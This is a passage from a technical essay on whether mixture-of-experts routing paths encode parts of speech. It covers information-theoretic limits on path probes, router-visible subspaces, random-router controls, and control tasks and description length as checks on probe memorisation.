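Only the last two columns distinguish the three routers reliably. Antoine and colleagues reported neither test. They split tokens at random, so most common words appear in both the training and test sets.

Overall accuracy can't settle the matter either. The baseline fails on about 9% of tokens, or roughly 3,500 of the 39,000 in the test set, and these are mainly the tokens for which context matters most. The probe for Phi-3.5-MoE gets 89% of all tokens right, but it could reach that figure with all of those 3,500 right or none of them. The researchers could find out by counting the probe's correct answers on these tokens alone, without training a new probe.

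A stricter version would combine both tests by training the probe without any form of "record" and then testing whether it can distinguish the noun from the verb. This would rule out memorising the word and its usual tag. Topic could still help the probe, because "record" is probably a noun more often in sports reports than in instructions for using a microphone. Closely matched sentences such as "they want a record" and "they want to record" would reduce that problem. Researchers could also train probes on the middle layers only, where the router has less access to token identity. If overall accuracy fell but accuracy on ambiguous words did not, the early and late layers would have contributed mainly information about the word itself.

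Another way to measure how much a probe memorises is to train it on random labels. This control task works for any kind of probe, not only those trained on paths.

### When the tag depends on later words

Even a router that uses context perfectly can't distinguish the noun from the verb when "Record" begins a sentence, because a left-to-right model has not yet processed the words that follow. For the same reason, "that" takes the same path in "I know that man" and "I know that people lie", although it is a determiner in the first and, in the tag set that Antoine and colleagues used, a preposition in the second.

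The best accuracy that any path probe can reach is therefore at most

the average over all tokens of maxₜ P(t | the words up to and including this one)

where t ranges over the tags. If "that" after "I know" is a determiner in 20% of cases and a preposition in 80%, no probe can get more than 80% of them right from the path of "that" alone. This ceiling applies to ambiguous words especially, so a path probe that falls well short of 100% on them may still be using all the context available to it.

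The limit also affects pieces of words, such as the "human" of "humanities". The baseline receives the whole word, so some of its lead over the path probes could come from such tokens. The limit weakens one of the OpenMoE examples too. Xue and colleagues were struck that "an" went to the same few experts whether it was the article in "an apple" or the start of "another". If the model reads from left to right, the letters that distinguish the two come too late to affect the routing of "an". The "ed" example doesn't have this problem, because the rest of the word comes first.

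An encoder can use the words on both sides of a word, which may be one reason Arnold and colleagues found more sensitivity to context in their models' encoders than in the decoders. But the encoder and decoder also have different tasks, and Arnold and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to decoder-only models.

Researchers could get around the limit by also giving the probe the paths of later tokens, so that the path of "man" might help it tag "that". But the probe would then be combining information from several words, and a correct tag would no longer show that the router had distinguished the two uses. Researchers could instead present the sentence twice and probe the second copy, since the model has already processed the whole sentence by then. Olson and colleagues did something similar when they repeated the word after its sentence. However, the model may process a repeated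 sentence differently from ordinary text.

A hidden-state probe on the same token has the same limit, so its accuracy is a fairer standard for a path probe than the 97% that people reach when they can see the whole sentence.

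## What routing paths keep and lose compared with hidden states

A model computes a token's routing path from its hidden states, so the path can't contain anything about the token's part of speech that the hidden states lack. How much information the path loses and how easily a classifier can use the rest are open questions.

### Why a path cannot hold more than the hidden states

The limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For routing, the argument has three steps.

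1. After training, the router's weights no longer change. At each layer ℓ, the selected experts S_ℓ depend only on the hidden state h_ℓ.
2. The path P = (S₁, …, S_L) therefore depends only on H = (h₁, …, h_L), the token's hidden states at all the MoE layers.
3. No function of H can hold more information about the tag T than H does, so I(T; P) ≤ I(T; H).

The third step is the theorem itself. To see why it holds, write the information that H and P hold together in two ways:

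I(T; H, P) = I(T; H) + I(T; P | H)

I(T; H, P) = I(T; P) + I(T; H | P)

Anyone who knows H can work out P, so I(T; P | H) is zero. Subtracting one line from the other gives

I(T; H) − I(T; P) = I(T; H | P)

The right-hand side is never negative. It is the information about the tag that the path loses, which is what H would add for someone who already knew the path.

Suppose a layer receives four equally common hidden states, a and b from nouns and c and d from verbs. The hidden state determines the tag, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. The router sends a, b and c to expert 1, and d to expert 2. A token at expert 2 is always a verb, but a token at expert 1 is a noun with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty for three-quarters of the tokens. The choice of expert therefore keeps 1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits about the tag and loses 0.69.

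The first step doesn't hold for every design. A hash layer selects experts from the token ID, not the hidden state. The inequality still applies if H includes the word vector that enters the network, because that vector identifies the token. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks its tokens from a batch, so a token's path also depends on the other tokens. Random noise in the router doesn't affect the argument if it is unrelated to the tag.

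The bound applies only when the path is compared with the hidden states of all layers together. A single layer's selection can't hold more information than that layer's hidden state, but a path through 16 layers could hold more than the hidden state of any one layer. For example, in a two-layer model, the first hidden state might hold only a bit A and the second only a bit B, with a token being a noun when A and B are equal. If the bits are independent and each is 1 half the time, neither hidden state alone reveals anything about the tag, but a path that records both bits reveals it completely. Real models are less extreme because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Still, Li and Subramani found that probes identified a word's base form less accurately in late layers than in early ones, so a path that includes early choices could hold information that the last hidden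 state has lost.

The same inequality applies one step earlier, since the model computes its hidden states from the text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that, under a mild assumption, contextual word vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the original sentence. Probing a network therefore can't reveal more information about the label than the sentence already contains, but it is useful for measuring how easily a classifier can extract that information.

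### What a limited classifier can extract

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message holds as much information about its topic as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the usual sense, but it greatly increases how much of the information the reader can use.

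Their definition replaces the ideal observer with a family V of allowed classifiers, such as all linear ones. Each classifier f assigns probabilities to the tags. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(T | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(T | X), over all f in V

The usable information in an input X is the amount by which X lowers this penalty, compared with classifiers in V that receive no input:

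I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X)

The path can contain more usable information than the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (x, 1), and the router selects one of three experts, whose logits are 2x, −2x and 1.

| Tokens | x | Logits | Selected expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nouns | 1 | 2, −2, 1 | 1 |
| 100 other nouns | −1 | −2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 100 verbs | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

The hidden state and the expert each determine the tag, so both hold the full 0.92 bits. A linear probe on the hidden state gets only 67% right because, as with raw expert numbers, the verbs lie between the two groups of nouns. A linear probe on the one-hot expert choice gets 100% right. The path has no extra information, but selecting the highest logit is a non-linear step that makes the tags linearly separable here.

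*Data Checklist* (2024) describes the general case, in which a feature makes existing information more usable without creating any. If a path probe ever beats a hidden-state probe, this is one possible explanation. Xu and colleagues show that enlarging the classifier family V never increases the remaining uncertainty, and that if V contains every possible classifier, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. The data-processing inequality then holds again, and the effect disappears.

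Larger families need more data, however. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample. The bound grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. Having such a bound is an advantage of usable information over mutual information, which is very hard to estimate for inputs with thousands of coordinates.

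### The part of the hidden state that can affect routing

A path loses information in two stages. The router first reduces the hidden state to one logit per expert, and top-k selection then keeps only which experts have the highest logits. Ye and colleagues isolated the first stage by splitting the hidden state into a router-visible part, which can affect the logits, and a router-blind part, which can't.

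1. Factor the router's matrix with a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, and keep only the columns of V whose singular values are not zero. These columns are perpendicular directions that together span the rows of W.
2. Project the hidden state onto them. The router-visible part is h_vis = VVᵀh.
3. The rest, h_blind = h − h_vis, is perpendicular to every row of W. Therefore Wh_blind = 0, and the logits depend on h_vis alone.

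A small example is a router with two experts, whose rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The direction (1, 0, −1) is perpendicular to both rows, so the component of a hidden state along it is router-blind. The table shows the split for the two hidden states of "record" from the earlier example and for an invented hidden state of "song".

| Token | Hidden state | Router-visible part | Router-blind part | Logits |
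|---|---|---|---|---|
| "record", verb | (1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | 0, 2 |
| "record", noun | (2, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 2, 0.5 |
| "song", noun | (5, 0.5, −3) | (1, 0.5, 1) | (4, 0, −4) | 2, 0.5 |

This router gives the nouns "record" and "song" the same logits because the difference between them is entirely router-blind. The difference between the noun and the verb "record" is entirely router-visible, so a router like this would preserve the part of speech but not which word it was.

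The visible part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts, which is 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. This could still be enough to predict 15 tags, because a linear classifier for them uses at most 14 directions, but only if the span of the router's rows includes those directions.

In six models, Ye and colleagues found that the language of the text and the token's position, like token identity, lie mainly in the router-blind part at every layer. They did not probe for parts of speech.

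These results are harder to interpret because the two parts differ greatly in size. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the blind part has 1,920 dimensions and the visible part 128, so we would expect the blind part to hold more information about most features even if the router's rows pointed in random directions. A probe could also predict the top expert from the blind part about 67% of the time, even though that part has no effect on the current layer's selection. A feature that a probe finds in the blind part may therefore be partly available in the visible part too.

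The routing path can still keep information that is router-blind at one layer, because each layer has its own router and its own split between blind and visible parts. Information in the blind part at one layer can therefore be visible at the next. Probes of the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65 to 75% of the time, compared with about 35% for probes of the visible part.

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues is less affected by size. They sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole hidden state, and then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers. Samples of ten tokens from one group contained on average 1.1 distinct tokens for the blind part, 1.4 for the whole state and 4.3 for the visible part. The visible part therefore groups different words together much more often.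 These counts don't measure whether the words share a part of speech, a meaning or a topic, but the examples in the paper are mostly of words that share a meaning.

A summary made for one purpose can retain information that the purpose doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere, and probed the scores the models gave to possible answer words. The two highest scores mostly reflected things that affect the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes given more scores could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question didn't mention. Router logits might likewise retain part of speech even if selecting good experts doesn't depend on it.

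### Similar hidden states and similar logits

The "song" example shows that quite different hidden states can get the same logits. Similar hidden states, by contrast, must get similar logits, which Wang and colleagues prove with the bound

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Here Π projects onto the few directions that account for most of the hidden states' size, and ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector within them. The proof writes the difference between two hidden states as a part along these directions plus a remainder, then applies the triangle inequality. If the remainder is small, two hidden states that are close along these directions must have similar logits.

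The bound is only an upper limit, so hidden states that are far apart can still have identical logits. In the table above, the two nouns are 4.2 units apart and have identical logits, while the noun and the verb "record" are 2.1 units apart and have logits that differ by 2.5.

Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. When they plotted the distance between router logits against the distance between hidden states, the points formed a triangle. Tokens with close hidden states always had close logits, but those with distant hidden states could have logits at any distance. They write in their abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the plot contradicts "necessary" because some tokens with distant hidden states had close logits.

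Similar logits usually select the same experts, but a tiny difference can reverse a near-tie. Except in those cases, different paths imply hidden states that are more than slightly different. Nouns and verbs that take the same path may still have very different hidden states, so a path probe's failure to separate two categories is poor evidence that the model doesn't distinguish them.

In an extreme case, the last layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical sets of experts to process two very different prompts, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's loss on prompts from four topics rose by less than 10%. Expert use diverged once the model began to write its answer. The researchers found no comparable overlap in a model that wasn't trained to reason before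 answering. In at least some models, then, late-layer paths may reveal less about input text than about generated text.

### Router logits and hidden states on the same tokens

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) directly compared probes of router logits and hidden states in *Routes of Reasoning*, though for reasoning behaviours, not grammar. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B write out its reasoning on 330 mathematics problems and split the text into 78,955 segments, each a sentence or clause. GPT-5.5 labelled each segment as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion, and every token inherited its segment's label.

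The probes were linear classifiers that received one token at a time. All used the same tokens, the same split into training and test problems, and the same amount of tuning. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the six labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 0 | 0.096 |
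| Router logits, best layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden states, same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

The hidden state at its best layer (14) leads the logits at their best layer (12) by five points. The data-processing inequality would suggest a lead in this direction, though the two layers aren't quite the same. Joining the logits of nine layers closes the gap. The inequality allows this, since several layers of logits can match or beat a single hidden state.

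To make the number of layers equal, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also took the hidden states of the same nine layers and compressed each to the 128 directions with the greatest variance. At equal size, the hidden states and router logits were about equally useful (a difference of 0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). The comparison leaves out the uncompressed hidden states of all nine layers, which have 18,432 numbers per token and hold at least as much information as the logits. A probe of those might score higher, given enough training data.

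The compressed hidden states also serve as a control for the router. The compression uses no labels or information about the experts, yet it preserves the reasoning behaviours as well as the router does. The router's directions therefore seem to have no special connection with the labels for these behaviours.

Much of the signal is available from the words themselves. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tested this on whole segments, giving each probe the same neighbouring context. Router logits scored 0.709, which was 8.5 points above the input word vectors at 0.624. Word counts weighted by rarity scored 0.566, and position in the text scored 0.124. On the longer segments, the logits scored 0.693 with the full segment and 0.677 without its first five tokens, so opening words such as "Wait" don't explain their lead. For parts of speech, the room for improvement would be smaller because the word alone usually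 determines the tag.

These figures come from router logits, whereas a routing path records only which experts were selected. In a separate experiment, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng trained a linear probe on the share of a segment's tokens routed to each expert, at four layers. It scored 0.701 on new texts from the same dataset and 0.561 on texts from other datasets. They report no hidden-state probe for this experiment, so it doesn't show how much information the selections lose compared with hidden states. The shares also average over a whole segment, typically 16 tokens, so they contain more detail than the yes-or-no selections for one token.

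Tan, Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of discarding the scores in *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), although the label they predicted is even further from grammar. They tested whether a text had been part of a model's fine-tuning data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, adding routing information to the usual evidence raised the share of such texts they detected in all nine combinations of model and text type. The gains were 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points with average routing probabilities and 2.8 to 10.4 points with selection frequencies, which did slightly better in four of the nine cases. Selections can therefore be about as informative as probabilities over a whole text, but discarding the scores may lose more information for a single token, where there is nothing to average.

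### A router with random weights

A path probe may succeed because of what the router has learned or, as Gopinath and colleagues' results with an untrained router suggest, only because the hidden states differ. Comparing the trained router with a random one can distinguish these explanations.

For this control, researchers record the hidden state that each router receives and compute which experts a random matrix of the same size as the router's would select. They never run those experts, so the hidden states stay the same. They then train a path probe on these selections. Unlike an untrained model, this control keeps everything the model has learned except the routers' weights.

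Take the two hidden states of "record" again, with four random rows.

| Expert | Random row | Logit for the verb (1, 2, −1) | Logit for the noun (2, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | (1, 1, −1) | 4 | 2.5 |

With k = 2, the router sends the verb to experts 4 and 2 and the noun to experts 4 and 1. A probe could use this step of the path to distinguish the two words, even though the router has learned nothing.

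In a real experiment, the random router would be at a disadvantage because it was not trained with load balancing, which spreads tokens over the experts. Subtracting the average hidden state first, or adding a bias to each random expert until the loads match those of the real experts, would make the comparison fairer. Repeating the test with several random matrices would also show how much the result depends on chance.

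In a related control, Tan and colleagues projected OLMoE's hidden states onto the 64-dimensional subspace spanned by each router's rows, and separately onto a random subspace of the same size. A classifier then predicted whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random text from the fine-tuning data above a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

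| Fine-tuning | Router's dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| One pass through the data | 0.522 | 0.515 |
| Two passes | 0.661 | 0.594 |

After two passes, the random dimensions improved on guessing by 58% as much as the router's dimensions did. Most of the signal came from the hidden states, and a smaller share came from the router's particular directions. When Tan and colleagues kept the router's weights fixed during fine-tuning, its dimensions again reached 0.661, so the result didn't depend on training the router on the new texts.

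The router's lead may not reflect anything specific to the label. Ye and colleagues found that router weights are largest on the coordinates where hidden states have the highest values. In six models, the top 2% of coordinates by size predicted the top expert 38 to 78% of the time, compared with 1 to 4% for a random 2%. A subspace that favours large coordinates probably captures more of most features than a random one. In *Routes of Reasoning*, the router had no lead over compressed hidden states, which also favour directions with high variance.

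Tan and colleagues' control uses projected hidden states and does not compute which experts a random router would select. It therefore tests only the first stage of the loss, from hidden state to logits. How well a random router's expert selections predict parts of speech has not yet been measured in the same way.

### Routing weights as text embeddings

Li and Zhou compared routing with hidden states on tasks that need an embedding (a vector that represents a whole text), such as grouping texts by topic or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They tested a vector of gate weights from all layers against the last token's hidden state at the last layer. They also combined the two by adding their similarity scores. The table gives averages over six types of task, and higher is better. For the lower three rows, they prompted the model to express the sentence's meaning in one word.

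| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Gate weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | none | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | none | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| OLMoE | none | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | one word | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | one word | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | one word | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

Gate weights alone sometimes beat the hidden state, and the combination beats both in every row. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the gate weights come from every layer, while the hidden state comes only from the last. Cosine similarity, the measure used to compare sentence pairs, also can't learn to ignore the coordinates that matter least, so a vector can hold the relevant information and still score badly.

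Li and Zhou partly addressed the difference in layers by averaging the hidden states of all layers. On five sets of sentence pairs, this lowered DeepSeekMoE's hidden-state score from 60.4 to 55.0, while gate weights scored 61.2. But averaging blends the layers, whereas the gate-weight vector has a separate section for each one, so a matched comparison would join the hidden states of all layers end to end.

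They also argue that routing vectors and hidden states hold different information, since the similarities computed from them correlate at only 0.51. However, hidden states from two different prompts correlate at 0.52, so changing the prompt produces almost as much disagreement as switching from hidden states to routing. The gains from combining routing with hidden states are better evidence that they complement each other, at least when using a method as simple as cosine similarity.

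### False gains from adding routing

Researchers can also give a probe routing alongside another input and check whether the probe improves. An improvement may not mean that routing holds new information. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. Their probes predicted whether a classifier's answer was correct, first from its confidence and then from its confidence plus measures of its routing.

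When the real labels were replaced with artificial ones drawn from the confidence alone, routing could add no information. A small neural network still showed an apparent gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe showed none.

The error came from how the software chose the final version of each probe. It kept the version with the best accuracy on validation data, but the researchers scored the probes by log loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. Selecting by accuracy kept the confidence-only probe after an average of 18 rounds of training, whereas selecting by log loss would have kept it after 56. The researchers therefore compared a poorly trained baseline with a better-trained probe. Selecting by log loss from the same training runs reduced false gains from 50 of 120 tests to none. When random numbers replaced routing, selecting by accuracy gave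 false gains in 80 of 120 tests, and selecting by log loss gave none.

Comparing the real routing with routing shuffled among the examples, a common control, still produced 308 false gains in a larger set of 1,920 tests. The corrected method can also miss real effects. When Liang and colleagues added a real but small routing signal, the method did not detect it in any of 40 trials. A more elaborate test, which compares the real routing with artificial routing that has a similar relation to the confidence scores, detected it in 21 of them.

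Antoine and colleagues used the same scikit-learn network but apparently left early stopping off, which is the default, so this fault probably doesn't affect their accuracies. It does matter when comparing a path probe with a hidden-state probe, because the two may need very different amounts of training.

### A fair comparison for parts of speech

A fair comparison would use one model and give every probe the same tokens, tags, train/test split, type of classifier and set of layers. OLMoE is convenient because it has only 16 layers. The table lists five inputs to compare, with invented results to show how to read them. Log loss is in bits per token, and usable information is the entropy of the tags (3.4 bits) minus the log loss.

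| Input from all 16 layers | Numbers per token | Log loss (invented) | Usable information (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 32,768 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Hidden states, 64 main directions per layer | 1,024 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Router logits | 1,024 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Selected experts, multi-hot | 1,024 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Experts selected by a random router | 1,024 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

In this invented case, the probe gets 0.5 bits less information from the path than from the hidden states. Only 0.1 bits are lost between the hidden states and the logits, and the other 0.4 are lost when the router discards the scores. The trained router's path gives 0.2 bits more than the random router's, so most of the information in the path would be there even without training the router. The router-visible part doesn't need a separate row, because a linear probe can recover it from the logits whenever the router's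 rows are independent.

A linear probe for 15 tags has about 490,000 weights when its input is the full hidden states and about 15,000 when its input is the path. Antoine and colleagues' 78,000 training tokens might be plenty for the path probe but too few for the hidden-state probe, and the path could then score higher simply because its probe is smaller. Researchers should tune the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, separately for each input and choose it by log loss on validation sentences. They should also repeat the experiment with progressively more training tokens. If the hidden-state probe keeps improving after the path probe has levelled off, the comparison with fewer tokens was misleading.

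A non-linear probe should also be trained on the same five inputs. If the path predicts tags better than the hidden states with a linear probe but worse with a non-linear one, top-k selection has made the tags easier to decode linearly without preserving more information about them. Separate results for each layer would show where the path loses the most information, since a distinction can have no effect on routing at one layer but affect it at the next.

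Finally, all five inputs need separate scores on ambiguous words and on words held out of training. The hidden states and the path might have nearly equal overall scores but very different scores on words like "record", which can be a noun or a verb.

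## What probe accuracy shows about what a model has learned

Antoine and colleagues asked whether routers had acquired linguistic knowledge, and they took the accuracy of their path probes as a sign that routers capture syntax. That inference requires four steps.

1. A probe can predict the tags from the paths.
2. The paths carry information about the tags, so the accuracy isn't just the probe's own work.
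3. Training put this information there.
4. The information concerns grammatical categories, not other properties that tend to go with them.

The same reasoning leads from a hidden-state probe's accuracy to the claim that a model has learned parts of speech. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that researchers have taken good accuracy to show the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms. Accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information.

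The first step only requires a probe to be more accurate than always guessing the most common class. A probe can fail this test even when its accuracy looks high. In *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, probes identified speech acts with 95 to 97% accuracy, but the most common class made up 84 to 96% of the test examples. Path probes pass easily, with 75 to 89% accuracy compared with 18% for always answering "noun".

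### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so the probe itself may learn to tag words. If the hidden states of "concert" are recognisable, the probe can memorise that they go with NOUN, just as it could memorise any other label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by giving each word form a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. They drew these tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. The random tags in this table are invented.

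| Sentence | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| they record the concert | PRON VERB DET NOUN | NOUN ADP VERB ADV |
| she broke the record | PRON VERB DET NOUN | DET NOUN VERB ADP |

"Record" has the random tag ADP in both sentences, although its real tag changes. Since the random tags follow no pattern, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

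selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, using Penn Treebank text with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

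The three probes predict real tags equally well, but the 1,000-unit probe could have reached most of its score by memorising, though this doesn't prove that it did. Using fewer hidden units or fewer training sentences made this probe more selective, while dropout, a common way to restrain large probes by randomly switching off units during training, made it slightly less selective.

Antoine and colleagues report no control task, but their probes were less able to memorise than Hewitt and Liang's. The Mixtral probe has 7,900 weights, connecting 64 inputs to 100 hidden units and these to 15 tags, while Hewitt and Liang's 1,000-unit probe has more than a million. The path probes also trained on about 78,000 tokens instead of 950,000. Their selectivity may therefore be fairly high, though a few hundred common words make up much of any English text, and a small probe might memorise those. The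 control task would only require retraining the probes on the same paths with random tags, giving all the pieces of a word the same tag.

### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Suppose researchers train a path probe and a hidden-state probe on the same tokens and get these results, which are invented.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 86% | 50% | 36 |
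| Hidden state | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The hidden-state probe is more accurate and the path probe is more selective. Both results could arise because hidden states identify words more clearly than paths do. If "concert" and "meal" take similar paths, a path probe can easily learn to tag both as nouns, but it can't easily learn to give them different random tags, such as ADV and DET.

The path's higher selectivity raises the possibility that the hidden-state probe's nine-point lead comes partly from memorising words, but it doesn't show that the path holds more information about parts of speech. To check, the researchers could shrink the hidden-state probe until it also gets only 50% of the random tags right. If it still gets 94% of the real tags right, memorising explains little of the lead, but if it falls to 86%, memorising could explain all of it. ELMo's results resemble the first outcome,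 since reducing the probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 12 points on random tags and hardly at all on real ones.

Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy and selectivity ranked two layers of ELMo in opposite orders. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. They suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. This result weakens some of the evidence that lower layers represent parts of speech best, because that evidence rests on accuracy alone. The same doubt applies to Antoine and colleagues' finding that early layers contribute most to path probes in three of their models.

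### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when knowing a language includes knowing many individual words. They also point out that a lookup table solves the control task as well as anything can. The table stores the tag of each word in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. If u is the share of test tokens whose words are new and m is the share with the most common tag, its accuracy is

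1 − u(1 − m)

With u = 5% and m = 18%, this is 96%. Real tagging differs because words such as "love" can take more than one tag.

This objection is reasonable if the goal is to measure how much information a signal holds, but less persuasive for finding out what a router has learned. A probe that memorises each word's path separately could also succeed with a hash layer, whose router has learned nothing.

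*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on random ones, which made it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the study suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random tags reflects the probe alone. The ELMo results support this doubt, since the same type of probe memorised more easily from one layer than from the other.

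High selectivity is also limited evidence, because a control task only detects whether a probe has memorised individual words. A probe that relies on a suffix shared by hundreds of words can still be highly selective, since the suffix helps it predict real tags but not random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property being probed.

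### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does. Imagine a sender who has both the hidden states and the tags, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits a small first block of tags, and both train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this with more and more data. A tag that the probe gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a tag with a probability of 1/8 costs three. With K possible tags and t₁ tokens in the first block, the total is

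description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(tags in the next block | hidden states, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The code is short when a probe picks up a general pattern from a few examples, and long when it has to learn each word separately. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the code was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word vectors that enter the network, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Description length would suit a comparison of paths with hidden states, because any extra examples that a probe with thousands of inputs needs make its code longer.

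### Untrained models

Even if a signal carries information about tags, that information may not come from training. A network with random weights still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe may be able to use the mixture to predict tags.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared an untrained LSTM encoder with trained ones, using a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table compares the untrained encoder's first layer with the best layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. Both networks process each sentence in both directions.

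| Share of the probe's training sentences | Word-form baseline | Untrained encoder | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe was trained on all the sentences, training the encoder raised tagging accuracy by only three points. With 1% of the sentences, it raised accuracy by 20 points, and the probe on the untrained encoder did worse than the word-form baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state. Probes on the untrained encoders did better than those on any trained encoder, so the trained encoders' lead on tags can't come from preserving the neighbouring words more faithfully.

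Auto-encoders trained to reproduce their input scored at most 93.1% with all the sentences, slightly less than the untrained encoder. Shi and colleagues used auto-encoders as their lower bound, so an untrained network might have been a stricter one.

More recently, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used untrained networks as the baseline for a statistical test. It trained probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT and measured how far the trained model's score exceeded theirs. The paper argues that comparing a model only with random guessing doesn't separate structure the model computed from structure already present in the input. Using many copies also shows how much the scores vary by chance, which a single untrained model can't show.

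Studies using other methods differ on how much training matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for automatic descriptions of features in trained and randomised models. The descriptions of grammatical experts in *The Expert Strikes Back* are also automatic, so they would be more convincing alongside descriptions of experts in an untrained model. By contrast, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in single dimensions of hidden states and found none in the untrained versions of two models and 11 in the untrained version of a third. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. The paper attributes the remaining signal in the untrained models to similarities between the input vectors.

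### What an untrained mixture-of-experts model would show

In an untrained MoE model, the token vectors and routers would be random. Every occurrence of "concert" would still start from the same vector, which would make up much of the hidden state, so most occurrences would probably take similar paths. The routing would be much like that of a hash layer, which assigns tokens to experts using a fixed random table, but with some variation from context. A path probe could learn the tags of common words from these paths and score well above 18%.

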